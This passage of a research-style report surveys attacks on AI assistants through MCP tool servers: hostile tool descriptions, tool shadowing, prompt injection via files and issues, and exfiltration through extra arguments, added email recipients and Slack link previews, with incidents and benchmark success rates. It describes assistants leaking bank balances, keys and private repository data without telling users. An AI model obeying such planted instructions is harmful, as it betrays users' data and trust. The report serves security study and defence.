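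A tool can do the same afterwards. The researchers wrote one described as validating financial data, which raised the share prices by 10% before returning them. Others were described as explaining error messages, checking database commands for mistakes, or detecting hostile prompts. Assistants called the hostile-prompt detector at the start of every kind of task the researchers tried, because it takes the user's prompt as its input. LangChain's collection already includes genuine tools for checking database commands and moderating text, so the hostile versions wouldn't look out of place.

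When a legitimate tool does the same job, the attacker has to get the model to choose the hostile one. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite a tool's description and kept the versions that models chose most often. In a separate test, a hostile search tool advertised as fast competed with an ordinary Google search tool, and the Qwen2.5 model picked the hostile one for all 30 queries.

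Li, Liao and Cui built a scanner named Chord to measure how many tools an attacker could attach to in this way. They collected 281 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, another framework for building agents, and tested the 66 that they could set up without paid accounts or elaborate preparation. For each one, Chord had GPT-4o write a hostile companion tool, then ran an assistant on five suitable tasks with the companion set to run before the target tool and on five with it set to run after.

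Chord hijacked 50 of the 66 tools (75%), harvested data in 48 cases (72%) and polluted results in 45 (68%). All three percentages are shares of the 66 tools, although the paper's introduction describes the last two as shares of the hijacked tools. As shares of the 50 hijacked tools, they would be 96% and 90%.

These figures count a tool as vulnerable even if the attack succeeded in only one of five rounds, though it usually succeeded in more. The median success rate was 100% for companions placed before the target in both frameworks, and 60% (LangChain) or 80% (Llama-Index) for those placed after. The researchers confirmed the successes by hand and regard their totals as a lower bound, because a human attacker might succeed where the scanner failed.

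A tool could count among the 66 vulnerable ones without having faulty code. The news tool, for example, worked as its author intended. The researchers tested LangChain and Llama-Index tools rather than MCP servers, and assumed that a developer had already added the hostile tool. Li, Liao and Cui argue that the attack carries over to MCP because MCP hosts also let the model choose tools by their descriptions. That argument is sound for the mechanism, but the rates are less certain to carry over because the researchers collected the tools between October 2024 and March 2025 and used a model from that period.

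### Defences against helpful-looking tools

Li, Liao and Cui then picked ten of the 50 hijacked tools at random and repeated the attacks with four defences, one at a time:

- AirGap reviews the data in each call and removes what the user's request doesn't need.
- The tool filter asks a model, before the task starts, to keep only the necessary tools.
- Spotlighting puts markers around tool results and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them.
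- The injection detector is a small trained model that classifies each result as safe or hostile.

In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate when the hostile tool ran before the target, and the second when it ran after.

| Defence | Hijacking | Harvesting | Polluting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% / 73.3% | 49.4% / 45.8% | 17.7% / 40.7% |
| AirGap | 65.6% / 74.3% | 54.9% / 43.8% | 11.1% / 46.7% |
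| Tool filter | 67.4% / 56.5% | 51.1% / 61.5% | 12.9% / 43.5% |
| Spotlighting | 60.5% / 79.0% | 59.0% / 40.2% | 18.6% / 35.3% |
| Injection detector | 76.9% / 75.9% | 50.0% / 61.5% | 20.0% / 28.6% |

Several attacks succeeded more often with a defence than without one. The researchers attribute this to randomness in the model's output, so small reductions elsewhere in the table are also weak evidence that a defence works. None of the defences came close to stopping hijacking.

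The way the defences work explains most of this. Spotlighting and the detector look for instructions in tool results, but these hostile tools return only data, such as a ticker, and the text that steers the assistant is in their descriptions. AirGap removes data unrelated to the request, but the attackers asked for related data, such as the user's address during a search for nearby airports. The tool filter removed many hostile tools, and the researchers judged it the most effective of the four. But it sometimes removed the legitimate tool too, and a hostile tool could get past it if its description called the tool necessary.

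Li, Liao and Cui also found that models with stronger reasoning were usually more susceptible, because they better understood how the companion tool related to its target. If that still holds, greater capability alone won't solve the problem. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions may also do little here, because it is reasonable to use a tool that converts company names into tickers.

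### Instructions spread across tools

The model can also apply instructions from one tool's description to another tool. Guo and colleagues started with an adding tool like Invariant's, whose note parameter collected the user's files. They then added a division tool with an unexplained note parameter and a description that said only that it divided two numbers. In three of ten runs, the assistant passed private data to the division tool as well.

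Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The adding tool in the experiment contained hostile text, although Guo and colleagues present the attack as one in which neither tool looks malicious by itself. The result therefore mainly shows that a convention can spread from a poisoned tool to a clean-looking one. It can also spread into new code. When they asked the assistant to write a subtraction tool, it often copied the note parameter along with its harmful purpose, and this worked in seven of ten attempts.

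In 2026, researchers split an instruction across several tools so that no single description looked hostile. The Hacker News (2026) reported one such set of tests, which ASSET Research Group ran in isolated projects with fake credentials. A reviewer who approves descriptions one at a time could pass every part of such an instruction, because the descriptions appear together only in the model's context.

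## How the data is taken and sent out

Once hostile text is in the context, an attacker can steal data by having one tool call read private data into the conversation and a later call send it out. Reading the data requires the user's permission because it is private, but sending it often requires no one's permission.

### The weather server and the bank account

Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, used a hostile weather server to find out the balance of a real bank account. They built it by adding fewer than 25 lines to the sample weather server that Anthropic's documentation uses to teach beginners. The set-up took under two hours and cost nothing.

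One addition to the sample code was a tool named `send_research_data`, which forwards whatever it receives to a web address. A free service issued that address in about a second, without requiring an account, and shows the holder everything that arrives there. The other addition was a prompt template offering personalised weather advice, which gave the model a numbered list of helpful-looking steps. These included checking the user's finances, supposedly so that the advice could suggest a taxi or public transport to suit the budget. The template described sending the data off as a way to improve the service. The rest of the sample code was unchanged, so the forecasts were real.

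The user was one of the authors, running Claude Desktop on a computer with two servers connected. One was the weather server. The other was a simple server for Monzo, a British bank, with an access token for the author's personal account. The theft then went as follows:

1. The user picked the weather server's template, and its text entered the conversation.
2. The model called the weather server's forecast tool and got a forecast.
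3. The model found `account.balance` among the Monzo server's tools and called it. The balance entered the context.
4. The model called `send_research_data` with the balance, the user's location and the time.

The attacker's page showed £1,469.36, together with the location and timestamp. The user saw weather advice.

Claude Desktop asked for approval before each of these tool calls. Croce and South assumed that the user would accept, since each request fitted the promise of personalised advice. The user therefore formally authorised every step of the theft.

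| Step | Whose permission it used | What could have refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the template | The user's own choice | The user |
| Fetching the forecast | Nobody's, as forecasts are public | The user, at the approval prompt |
| Reading the balance | The user's, through the token that the Monzo server held | The user, or Monzo if the token had expired |
| Sending the balance out | Nobody's, as the address accepts data from anyone | The user, at the approval prompt |

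The confused deputy appears in the third row, where Monzo received a valid token from its customer's own computer. In the fourth row, the attacker has no access check to get past, because sending a number to a web address requires no special permission. To block the request, a system would have had to recognize that the number was a bank balance and that the user hadn't asked to share it.

Croce and South describe several limits on the attack. The victim must already have connected a server that gives access to valuable data. Monzo's login expires after 30 hours, and the theft has to happen before then because the attacker relies on the victim's access. A careful user might also question why a weather service needs to send data anywhere. The address that collects the stolen data expires after seven days without activity, but anyone who guesses it can read the data too. Croce and South conclude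 that the practical risk is mainly to people with valuable connections and little security awareness.

The test has other limits. The person approving the calls knew what they were for, so we can't infer from the test how many ordinary users would have approved them. The paper reports a successful theft but not the number of attempts. The attack began with a prompt template, which is an easier start for the attacker than a line buried in a forecast. The model only read a balance, and nobody tried to make a payment.

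The weather server also ran on the victim's computer. A local server runs with the user's permissions, so it could probably have searched the disk for the Monzo token without using the model. The route through the assistant matters more when the hostile server is remote, because its operator can't run code on the victim's machine but can still put text into the context. None of the four steps requires the weather server to be local.

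### Four kinds of outlet

An outlet is any tool call or side effect through which data can reach an outsider. `send_research_data` only sends data, so it is about the most conspicuous outlet an attacker could choose, and the others are harder to notice.

| Outlet | Example | What carries the data out | What a person checking the call would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostile server's own sending tool | The weather server's `send_research_data` | The hostile server | A call that exists to send data |
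| An extra argument in a call to the hostile server | Invoices attached to a check of bank details | The hostile server | An expected call with an unexpected field |
| A trusted tool, misused | An email with an added recipient | The trusted service, with the user's permission | An expected call with a wrong detail |
| A side effect of a trusted tool | A link preview in a chat message | The chat company's own computers | A message to the right channel, with a link in it |

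#### An extra argument

Invariant Labs' adding tool, which collected the user's files in a "note" field, used this outlet. Microsoft (2026) works through a business version, published on 30 June. A finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making custom assistants, to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent has three connectors:

- an MCP server for Dataverse, a Microsoft business database, which holds the list of approved suppliers
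- a connector to Outlook, for correspondence with suppliers
- another company's "invoice enrichment" MCP server, which checks bank details against an outside database

The manager responsible for the service approves the enrichment server without a separate security review. A developer later pushes an update to it. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but its hidden description now tells the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the result to the call as an extra parameter, supposedly because fraud checking requires it. If the organisation's settings don't require fresh approval for a changed description, the change takes effect at once.

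An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent queries Dataverse with the analyst's permissions, collects the invoices and includes them in the enrichment call. The server passes the invoices to the attacker and replies that the details are valid, so the analyst gets an answer that looks normal.

Unlike the weather theft, this attack does not need a suspicious extra call at the end. The agent was going to contact the enrichment server anyway, and the server was already on the list of permitted destinations. Only the contents of one argument are wrong. The attacker also controls the tool's schema, so they can add a field to hold the stolen data. A rule against sending the server any finance data would break the tool, because the tool is meant to check bank details. A workable rule would have to allow one supplier's account number but block thirty unpaid invoices.

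Microsoft says the pattern reflects techniques "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but gives no details of any affected organisation. The Hacker News (2026), covering the post in June, describes the invoice example as built to show the pattern, with no named victim. The example is best read as a worked scenario from a company that sees many attacks and sells the controls it recommends.

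#### A trusted tool, misused

The attacker doesn't need a server to receive the stolen data. When Invariant Labs' hostile description redirected the user's email, the mail server itself delivered the message. *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You* (Totten, 2026) describes a variant in which a changed description tells the agent to copy an attacker on every email. This is harder to notice because the intended recipient still gets the message.

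Here the assistant uses the user's authority both to read the data and to send it out. Any tool that sends, shares or publishes can be used for this, including one that invites an outside guest to a calendar event or posts a public comment.

#### A side effect

Slack, the workplace chat service, fetches a linked page when someone posts a link, to display a preview. Slack calls this unfurling. If the link's address contains stolen text, the fetch delivers that text to whoever runs the website, even if nobody clicks the link.

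Anthropic's original Slack server for MCP left link previews on when it posted messages. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, a security blog post, demonstrates with Claude Desktop how an attacker can use these previews to steal data. The user asks the assistant to analyse a document and post a summary for the team. The document contains instructions to read the last message in a different Slack channel and add a link to the attacker's web server with that message in its address. The summary goes to a private channel, as the user intended, but moments later Slack's preview bot requests the link and so sends the other channel's message to the attacker. In a second demonstration, invisible characters in a source code file led Claude Code to leak an API key from a developer's settings file in the same way.

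The preview can leak data to an attacker even when an administrator has restricted the Slack server to a single private channel. With that restriction in place, a user might reasonably let the assistant post without supervision, since the worst outcome seems to be a silly message that colleagues can see. The preview also hides the leak from the victim's network, because Slack's computers send the request to the attacker and the victim's own machine contacts only Slack.

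The blog Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, though it's unclear whether the report was the reason. It had no plan to patch the flaw. At the time, people were still downloading the server more than 14,000 times a week. Turning previews off with two settings fixes the flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The security firm VulnCheck assigned that score, and the blog's author preferred 7.5.

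Both leaks were demonstrations in which the hostile text came from files. But text from a hostile server could send data out through the same channel, and the blog notes that the leaked data could come from other MCP servers or from the conversation history.

### What the reported cases involve

Public reports of MCP security failures cover several different things, and only some of them involve a misled assistant.

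| Case | Did hostile text steer the assistant? | Did data pass from one server to another? | Real attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub server, May 2025 | Yes | No, only one server took part | Demonstration |
| Slack server, May 2025 | Yes | Not in the main demonstration | Demonstration |
| Asana, May to June 2025 | No | No, between customers of one server | No, a bug |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | No | No | Yes |
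| Git and filesystem servers, 2025 | Yes | One server's output changed what the other did | Demonstration |
| Mittwald, 2026 | No | No | Yes |

#### GitHub: one server, two kinds of content

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an assistant that can read both public and private repositories.

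The researchers created an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories, and put hostile instructions in an issue on the public one. They then had the account's owner ask Claude 4 Opus, through Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The model read the issue, opened the private repositories and wrote information from them into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

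Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default. Invariant points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Every part of this attack went through GitHub's official server, which worked as designed. The owner's access token covered both the private repositories and the public one, and the attack misused a trusted tool to send the data out. Invariant says GitHub can't fix the problem by changing the server, because the fault lies in how the whole agent system combines public text with private access. Keeping each server in its own context wouldn't have helped either, because the private and public repositories needed to be kept apart within a single server's data.

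#### Git and filesystem: two honest servers combined

Anthropic maintains an official MCP server for using Git on a user's own computer. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in it. Cyata sells security controls for AI agents.

An administrator could restrict the Git tool server to one repository, but the server never checked the model's requests against that setting (CVE-2025-68145). One of its tools would turn any folder into a Git repository, including a folder of login keys (CVE-2025-68143). Another passed text from the model straight to the Git program, which let an attacker overwrite files (CVE-2025-68144). To exploit these flaws, an attacker only had to place text where the assistant would read it, such as in a project's README file or on a web page.

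Using the first two flaws, an attacker could get the assistant to read private files into its context. Cyata classes this as "no direct exfiltration" because the Git server offered no way to send the files out, but a second connected server could provide one.

Cyata found a more serious attack that combines the Git server with Anthropic's filesystem server, which reads and writes files. A Git repository's configuration file can name commands for Git to run when it processes files. The Git server could create a repository in a folder of the attacker's choosing, and the filesystem server could write the configuration file. The next ordinary Git operation then ran the attacker's code, which could send out data without involving the model. Each server did something that looks harmless on its own, but the Git server acted on a file that the filesystem server had written. Cyata says its flaws work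 on any configuration. That is true of the file access, but running code also required a way to write files, through either the filesystem server or the code editor.

Anthropic marked Cyata's first report, of 24 June 2025, as merely informative a day later. It reopened the case in July after a second report showed code execution, and accepted it in September. Anthropic removed the repository-creating tool in version 2025.9.25, according to *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Cyata recommends version 2025.12.18 or later, which fixes all three flaws.

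#### postmark-mcp: a server stealing from its own users

Postmark is a company that sends email for other businesses' software. In September 2025 someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, found that its author had copied the code from Postmark's genuine MCP server. From version 1.0.16 the copy had one extra line that blind-copied the author on every email the server sent. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and hadn't published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

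This was a real theft by a hostile server, but it differed from the weather-and-bank attack because no hostile text reached the model. The assistant asked the server to send an email to the right person, and the server's code then added an extra recipient. An approval prompt would have shown only the correct address. The server stole only what the user had deliberately given it, so neither a more cautious model nor a separate context would have prevented the theft.

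The scale of the theft is much less certain than the mechanism. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, by about 300 organisations sending 10 to 50 emails a day each. From this it estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, a figure it calls a guess. Paubox, an email security company, puts the package's total at 1,643 downloads before its removal. Koi also says that developers had relied on the tool for a long time before it became malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, users had only two days to come to trust the fifteen clean versions, and the estimate of 300 dependent organisations looks high.

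The author deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. Copies already on people's computers kept working, and kept copying the mail.

#### Asana and Mittwald: failures inside one company's server

Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users from another. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that Asana took the server offline, told customers on 16 June and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs. The shutdown lasted from 5 to 17 June, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025). Asana said that the exposure didn't result from an attack, and there was no indication that anyone had looked at another customer's information. The server had failed to keep its own customers' data separate, a fault that would have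 existed even if no customer had connected any other server.

The German web host Mittwald had a more damaging failure. Its MCP server let customers' assistants manage their hosting accounts. An attacker used a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, compares the flaw to any other weak point in a company's online services. The attacker stole the credentials directly, so they didn't need to trick a deputy into using them.

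### Server-to-server theft in actual use

Searches of public incident reports up to early December 2026 found no documented case of one server using a shared assistant to steal a real victim's data from another server, as in the weather-and-bank example.

The closest example is SANDWORM_MODE, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that appeared in npm packages in February 2026. According to SecurityWeek, the packages posed as popular developer tools, including Claude Code, and npm has since removed them. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* describes how the worm wrote its own MCP server into a hidden folder and added it to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and Windsurf, another code editor, so that the assistant would treat it as a trusted server. The server contained instructions for the assistant to read the user's SSH keys and other credentials and send them out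 without mentioning it. SC Media also reports the planted server and its hidden instructions.

So criminals have tried to use an assistant as a confused deputy through MCP, but two parts of the weather-and-bank pattern are missing. The credentials were in files on the developer's computer, whereas Croce and South took data that another connected server supplied. Also, no one is named in these accounts as having lost data through the planted server rather than through the worm's other methods. The worm was already running on the machine and could steal credentials directly. It may have added a server to disguise the theft, since a coding assistant that opens files attracts little attention.

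A campaign from late 2026 suggests why criminals don't attack through the model more often. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports on servers that posed as tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. When a Windows user connected one to a coding assistant, it installed malware before the assistant had made any tool calls. Part of the malware watched the clipboard and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of 23 belonging to the attackers. Those addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices, though that total measures incoming money rather than victims' losses.

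Apiiro, the firm that analysed the campaign, found that it didn't depend on planted instructions. Once someone installs a local server, the attacker has a program that runs with that person's permissions and does what it was written to do every time. Getting a model to carry out a theft is less reliable and also requires the victim to have connected something valuable.

Poor detection may also partly explain the lack of reported attacks. Microsoft warns that its invoice scenario might raise no alert under default settings, and someone who later found money or documents missing would have little reason to suspect the weather server.

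The lack of cases is therefore decent evidence that this kind of theft isn't yet a common way to steal from people who install local servers, where attackers have an easier method. It is weaker evidence about remote servers, because an attacker can't plant malware just by getting someone to connect to one, so misleading the assistant is worth more effort. The user also has less to inspect because, as Totten points out, only a local server puts its code on the user's machine to read and pin.

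## How often the attacks succeed

The lack of known victims is weak evidence of how well server-to-server theft would work if someone tried it. Researchers estimate this by attacking assistants in test environments and reporting an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates for attacks that cross from one server to another range from under 1% to over 90%, sometimes within a single benchmark, so each rate needs to be checked against what the study tested.

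### MCP compared with direct tool calls

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested whether MCP itself makes an assistant easier to attack. They ran 847 attack scenarios on three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) with five MCP servers. Four were ordinary servers for files, git, a database and Slack, and they wrote the fifth to be hostile. They adapted 710 of the scenarios from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two sets of prompt-injection tests, and wrote the other 137 to cover attacks specific to MCP, such as those that use sampling or cross between servers. For comparison, they gave the same models equivalent tools as direct function calls, without MCP, and kept the hostile text, prompting method and network delay the same.

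| Attack | Direct tool calls | Through MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in data the assistant reads | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Cross-server attack | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Hostile sampling request | Not possible | 67.2% | None |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The paper's abstract reports that MCP raises success rates "by 23–41%", which doesn't match this table. The differences in the table run from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, or 53% to 211% as relative increases. Maloyan's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports the same 847 scenarios and gives the correct range in percentage points. It also gives an overall MCP rate of 53.7%, the simple average of the first three rows, and states that the rates apply to the configurations tested.

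A bigger problem is that the design doesn't explain the cross-server gap. Maloyan and Namiot attribute it to the lack of isolation between MCP servers, but an assistant that calls functions directly normally has no isolation either, because it reads all their results in one context. If the tools, the hostile text and the prompting were the same, the model should have behaved much the same way. Something else may have differed, such as how the results were laid out for the model, or what counted as crossing between servers in a set-up without servers. The 61.3% is decent evidence that cross-server attacks often worked on 2024 models, but the 19.7% is much weaker evidence that MCP was to blame.

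The cross-server comparison also probably uses a small part of the 847 scenarios, since the 137 new ones had to cover sampling as well. The paper breaks its results down by model only for sampling, where the attack success rate was 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Llama.

### Adding more servers

Maloyan and Namiot also varied the number of connected servers, one of which the attacker always controlled. The last column below gives the share of attacks that spread to other servers' operations.

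| Connected servers | Attack success rate | Spread to other servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

With *n* servers, the success rate is close to 1 − 0.522 × 0.8^(*n* − 1), which gives 58.2%, 66.6% and 78.6% for two, three and five servers. Each extra server gave the attack roughly a one-in-five chance of succeeding where it would otherwise have failed. The formula would put ten servers at 93%, but it is a curve through four points, and the tests stopped at five servers. Croce and South overstate the growth when they write that each new server "exponentially expands the attack surface". The success rate rises more slowly as servers are added, and the number of paths between servers grows with the square of *n*.

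Another test, *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), found almost no effect from connecting more servers. It gave GPT-4.1 the same 53 financial tasks with two, three and four servers connected, and the attacks succeeded on 23, 24 and 25 tasks (43.4%, 45.3% and 47.2%). Differences this small could easily be chance, especially since the same model's rate on financial tasks was 54.7% in the benchmark's main run. The two studies may disagree because they added different kinds of server. A new server that gives the attacker another target should raise the success rate, while one that the attack never uses should change it little. Neither paper separates these cases.

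*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, a VentureBeat article from November (Dhamsania, 2026), wrongly credits the 78.3% to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and links to a blog post by another security company, Cycode. The number and the five-server set-up match Maloyan and Namiot's table. Their paper cites a Unit 42 report on MCP when it introduces sampling, which may explain the mistake. The article also leaves out that one of the five servers was already hostile and that the models dated from 2024.

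Maloyan and Namiot say they analysed the "v1.0" specification of December 2024, presumably meaning the launch version. MCP identifies its versions by date, and according to Dhamsania the launch version is dated 5 November 2024 and the next one 26 March 2025. MCP has since deprecated sampling, the attack route with the highest success rate in Maloyan and Namiot's study, but the cross-server attack remains possible.

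### Telling the model to be careful

Maloyan and Namiot added a one-sentence rule to the system prompt that forbade passing data between servers unless the user confirmed it. The success rate of cross-server attacks fell from 61.3% to 47.2%.

Zong and colleagues tested a much longer safety prompt, which told the model to refuse suspicious requests, stop at unusual chains of tool calls and explain its reasons. Across 13 models and 20 kinds of attack, the average success rate went from 39.9% to 38.7%, a change that could be due to chance. The prompt cut the success rates of attempts to run malicious code and to steal credentials by more than 21 percentage points each, but raised the rate by 9.4 points for hostile tools with names like those of trusted ones and by 7.3 points for tools that advertise themselves as the best choice. Warnings about dangerous commands don't help a model tell which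 of two similar tools is genuine.

Models also largely ignore alarming tool descriptions. Zong and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of harmless tools to say that the tools were dangerous and might expose sensitive information, but all four models they tested still called them. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did make a new code repository private as a precaution.

### The weakest link

A paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, reports a much higher rate for one particular attack. In *Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, a compromised server offers a covert logging tool, and the assistant calls it of its own accord in 90.7% of 360 interactions. The tool captured every one of the banking operations that the assistant carried out through another server. (No whole number out of 360 gives 90.7%, so the figure is presumably an average of several rates.)

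The attacker doesn't have to get the model to plan a theft, because a logging tool looks routine, and a model that treats logging as part of its job will pass along whatever it has just done. Assistants also called the helpful-looking tools in *Les Dissonances* without being asked. The paper's abstract doesn't name the models or the approval settings, and both could change the rate a lot.

From this result the paper draws a "weakest-link property", which is that the least secure connected server limits the confidentiality of all the data the assistant can reach. If security is measured as a probability, the property becomes an inequality. Let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be the probabilities that each of the *n* servers stays honest, and let *C* be the probability that all the data stays confidential. Then

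*C* ≤ min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ).

If any hostile server can capture everything, the data is safe only when every server is honest. The chance of that is at most the chance that the least trustworthy server is honest. Suppose the bank's server has a 99.9% chance of staying honest and the weather server has a 95% chance. Connecting both to one host lowers the maximum chance that the bank data is safe from 99.9% to 95%.

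The inequality assumes that a hostile server always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability *q*, the ceiling rises to 1 − *q* × (1 − min *s*ᵢ). If *q* is 90.7%, the weather server gives a ceiling of about 95.5%, so the correction hardly matters. If *q* were 5%, the ceiling would be 99.75%, and the weather server would be a much smaller worry.

The weakest-link formula gives only an upper limit on the chance that all of a user's servers stay honest, and the real chance can be well below it when there are many servers. For five servers that each have a 98% chance of staying honest, the limit is 98%, but if they go bad independently, the chance that all five stay honest is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. A user with many fairly trustworthy servers can therefore be worse off than a user with one slightly doubtful one.

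### Results with newer models

Zong and colleagues built their benchmark on real MCP servers, with 245 tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search. Each task contains one attack, and automatic checks record separately whether the user's task was completed and whether the attack succeeded. Overall attack success rates against the 13 models, all from 2024 or 2025, ranged from 29.8% (Qwen3-235B) to 48.2% (o4-mini). Tool shadowing succeeded in 4 to 11 of 21 tasks (19% to 52%), depending on the model.

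Those rates partly depend on how capable the models were. Even without an attack, the models completed only 16% to 46% of the tasks, and an assistant that fails partway through a task may never reach the point where the attack takes effect. Attacks also tended to succeed more often against models that completed more tasks under attack, with a correlation of 0.57. Because a weak model can look safe, its attack success rate is best read alongside its task success rate.

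*MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested finished products instead, with 15 attempts at each of 17 attacks. In the February 2026 version, prompt injection never succeeded against Claude Desktop running Claude Opus 4.5 and always succeeded against Cursor on its default settings. This result is useful to someone choosing between the products, but they differ in their models, system prompts and safeguards, so it's unclear which of these caused the difference.

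Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (*COPEX*, October 2026) tested nine models, keeping everything around the model fixed. They ran 125 scenarios, five for each of 25 kinds of attack, three times on each model. The table gives the results for four models from 2026 on the attacks closest to the weather-and-bank case. Each model's figure for a single attack covers 15 runs.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok 4.3 | Average of nine models |
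|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in a file | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 53.3% |
| Hostile content in a tool response | 20% | 46.7% | 100% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Tool description that changes the user's inputs | 0% | 66.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 43.0% |
| Tool description that demands an unnecessary extra call | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51.9% |
| Look-alike server | 100% | 100% | 73.3% | 100% | 94.8% |
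| Look-alike tool | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 58.5% |
| Tool shadowing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| All 25 attacks | 44.3% | 67.5% | 74.1% | 81.6% | 64.4% |

Whether the hostile file worked depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed it, and GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 followed it every time. Newer models weren't reliably safer, since GPT-4.1, released a year before GPT-5.5, also never followed it. But all four models in the table usually accepted the look-alike server. This is probably because an impostor doesn't need to give the model any strange orders, and a model that sees only names and descriptions has little to check them against.

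The bottom row is the least informative. Two of the 25 attacks, one on a flawed client and one that redirects network traffic, succeeded in every run on every model because they work where the model can't see them. Including them raises every model's average regardless of how the model behaves.

### The same name for different tests

Birhan and colleagues' 0.7% success rate for tool shadowing is one success in 135 runs, whereas shadowing worked in seven or eight of ten attempts in the MCPXKIT tests by Guo and colleagues, described earlier. This gap may not mean that models have learned to resist shadowing, because results also differ between benchmarks on the same model. On GPT-4.1, Zong and colleagues recorded a 28.6% success rate for shadowing, and Birhan and colleagues recorded no successes in 15 runs. If the true rate were 28.6%, the chance of no successes in 15 independent runs would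 be less than 1%, so the two tests must differ.

Definitions of shadowing differ somewhat. Zong and colleagues mean a tool that modifies the behaviour of other tools, while Birhan and colleagues describe a malicious server that registers tools which "shadow legitimate tools". The term "data exfiltration" is more likely to mislead. In Birhan and colleagues' benchmark, its 85.2% success rate refers to getting the assistant to reveal its list of internal tools, not to stealing private data such as a bank statement.

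An assistant can call a hostile tool much more often than the attacker succeeds in stealing data. *A2M* (2026), which studies attacks that an optimiser tunes using records of the assistant's behaviour, reports both rates. GPT-5 called the hostile tool in roughly 65% to 76% of attempts, but the attacker's actual goal succeeded in none of them for two kinds of attack and in 22% for a third. Zhang, Li and colleagues divide their MCP Security Benchmark along similar lines, into attacks on the assistant's planning, its tool calls and its handling of the responses.

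Measured success rates also depend on how the attacks are scored. Birhan and colleagues scored six attacks both with fixed checks of what the tools had done and with a language model as judge. The average success rate was 76.7% with the fixed checks and 83.3% with the judge, and the gap for Grok 4.3 was 13 points. When they had a second model judge the main results again, the two judges agreed on 84.2% of runs. Yang and colleagues count an attack that fails for a technical reason, such as a missing file, as an execution error instead of a refusal. They divide successes by all attempts, so these errors lower the success rate even though the assistant did not resist the attack.

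A control run with no attack helps separate leaks caused by the attacker from leaks the assistant causes on its own. Li and colleagues saw credentials pass between servers with no attacker present, so a test that counts every such transfer as a successful attack would report successes even without an attack.

### When the grader knows the answer

In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) use their own experiment to show how badly a test that looks careful can go wrong. They gave four small open models some tools with clean descriptions and some with poisoned ones, and recorded attacks only with the poisoned ones, which looked like strong evidence that the poisoning worked.

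The grading program inflated the number of recorded attacks because its verdict depended on whether the tool text was poisoned. If the assistant used two tools exactly as the user had authorised, the program counted a success for the user when the text was clean and a success for the attacker when it was poisoned. When Ahmed and Abbas regraded the runs with a program that couldn't see whether the text was poisoned, 58 recorded attacks turned out to be authorised behaviour. Three transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding remained.

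The test's total of 10,200 runs was misleading. The models gave the same output whenever they received the same input, so repeating a run fifty times showed only that the software was consistent. The runs used only 180 distinct inputs, which came from 15 tasks.

Ahmed and Abbas suggest checking a test by keeping the assistant's behaviour fixed, changing only the label for whether an attack was present, and seeing whether the grade changes. If it does, the grade depends partly on the label, which is enough reason to discard the test's results. A test that passes this check may still be unsound.

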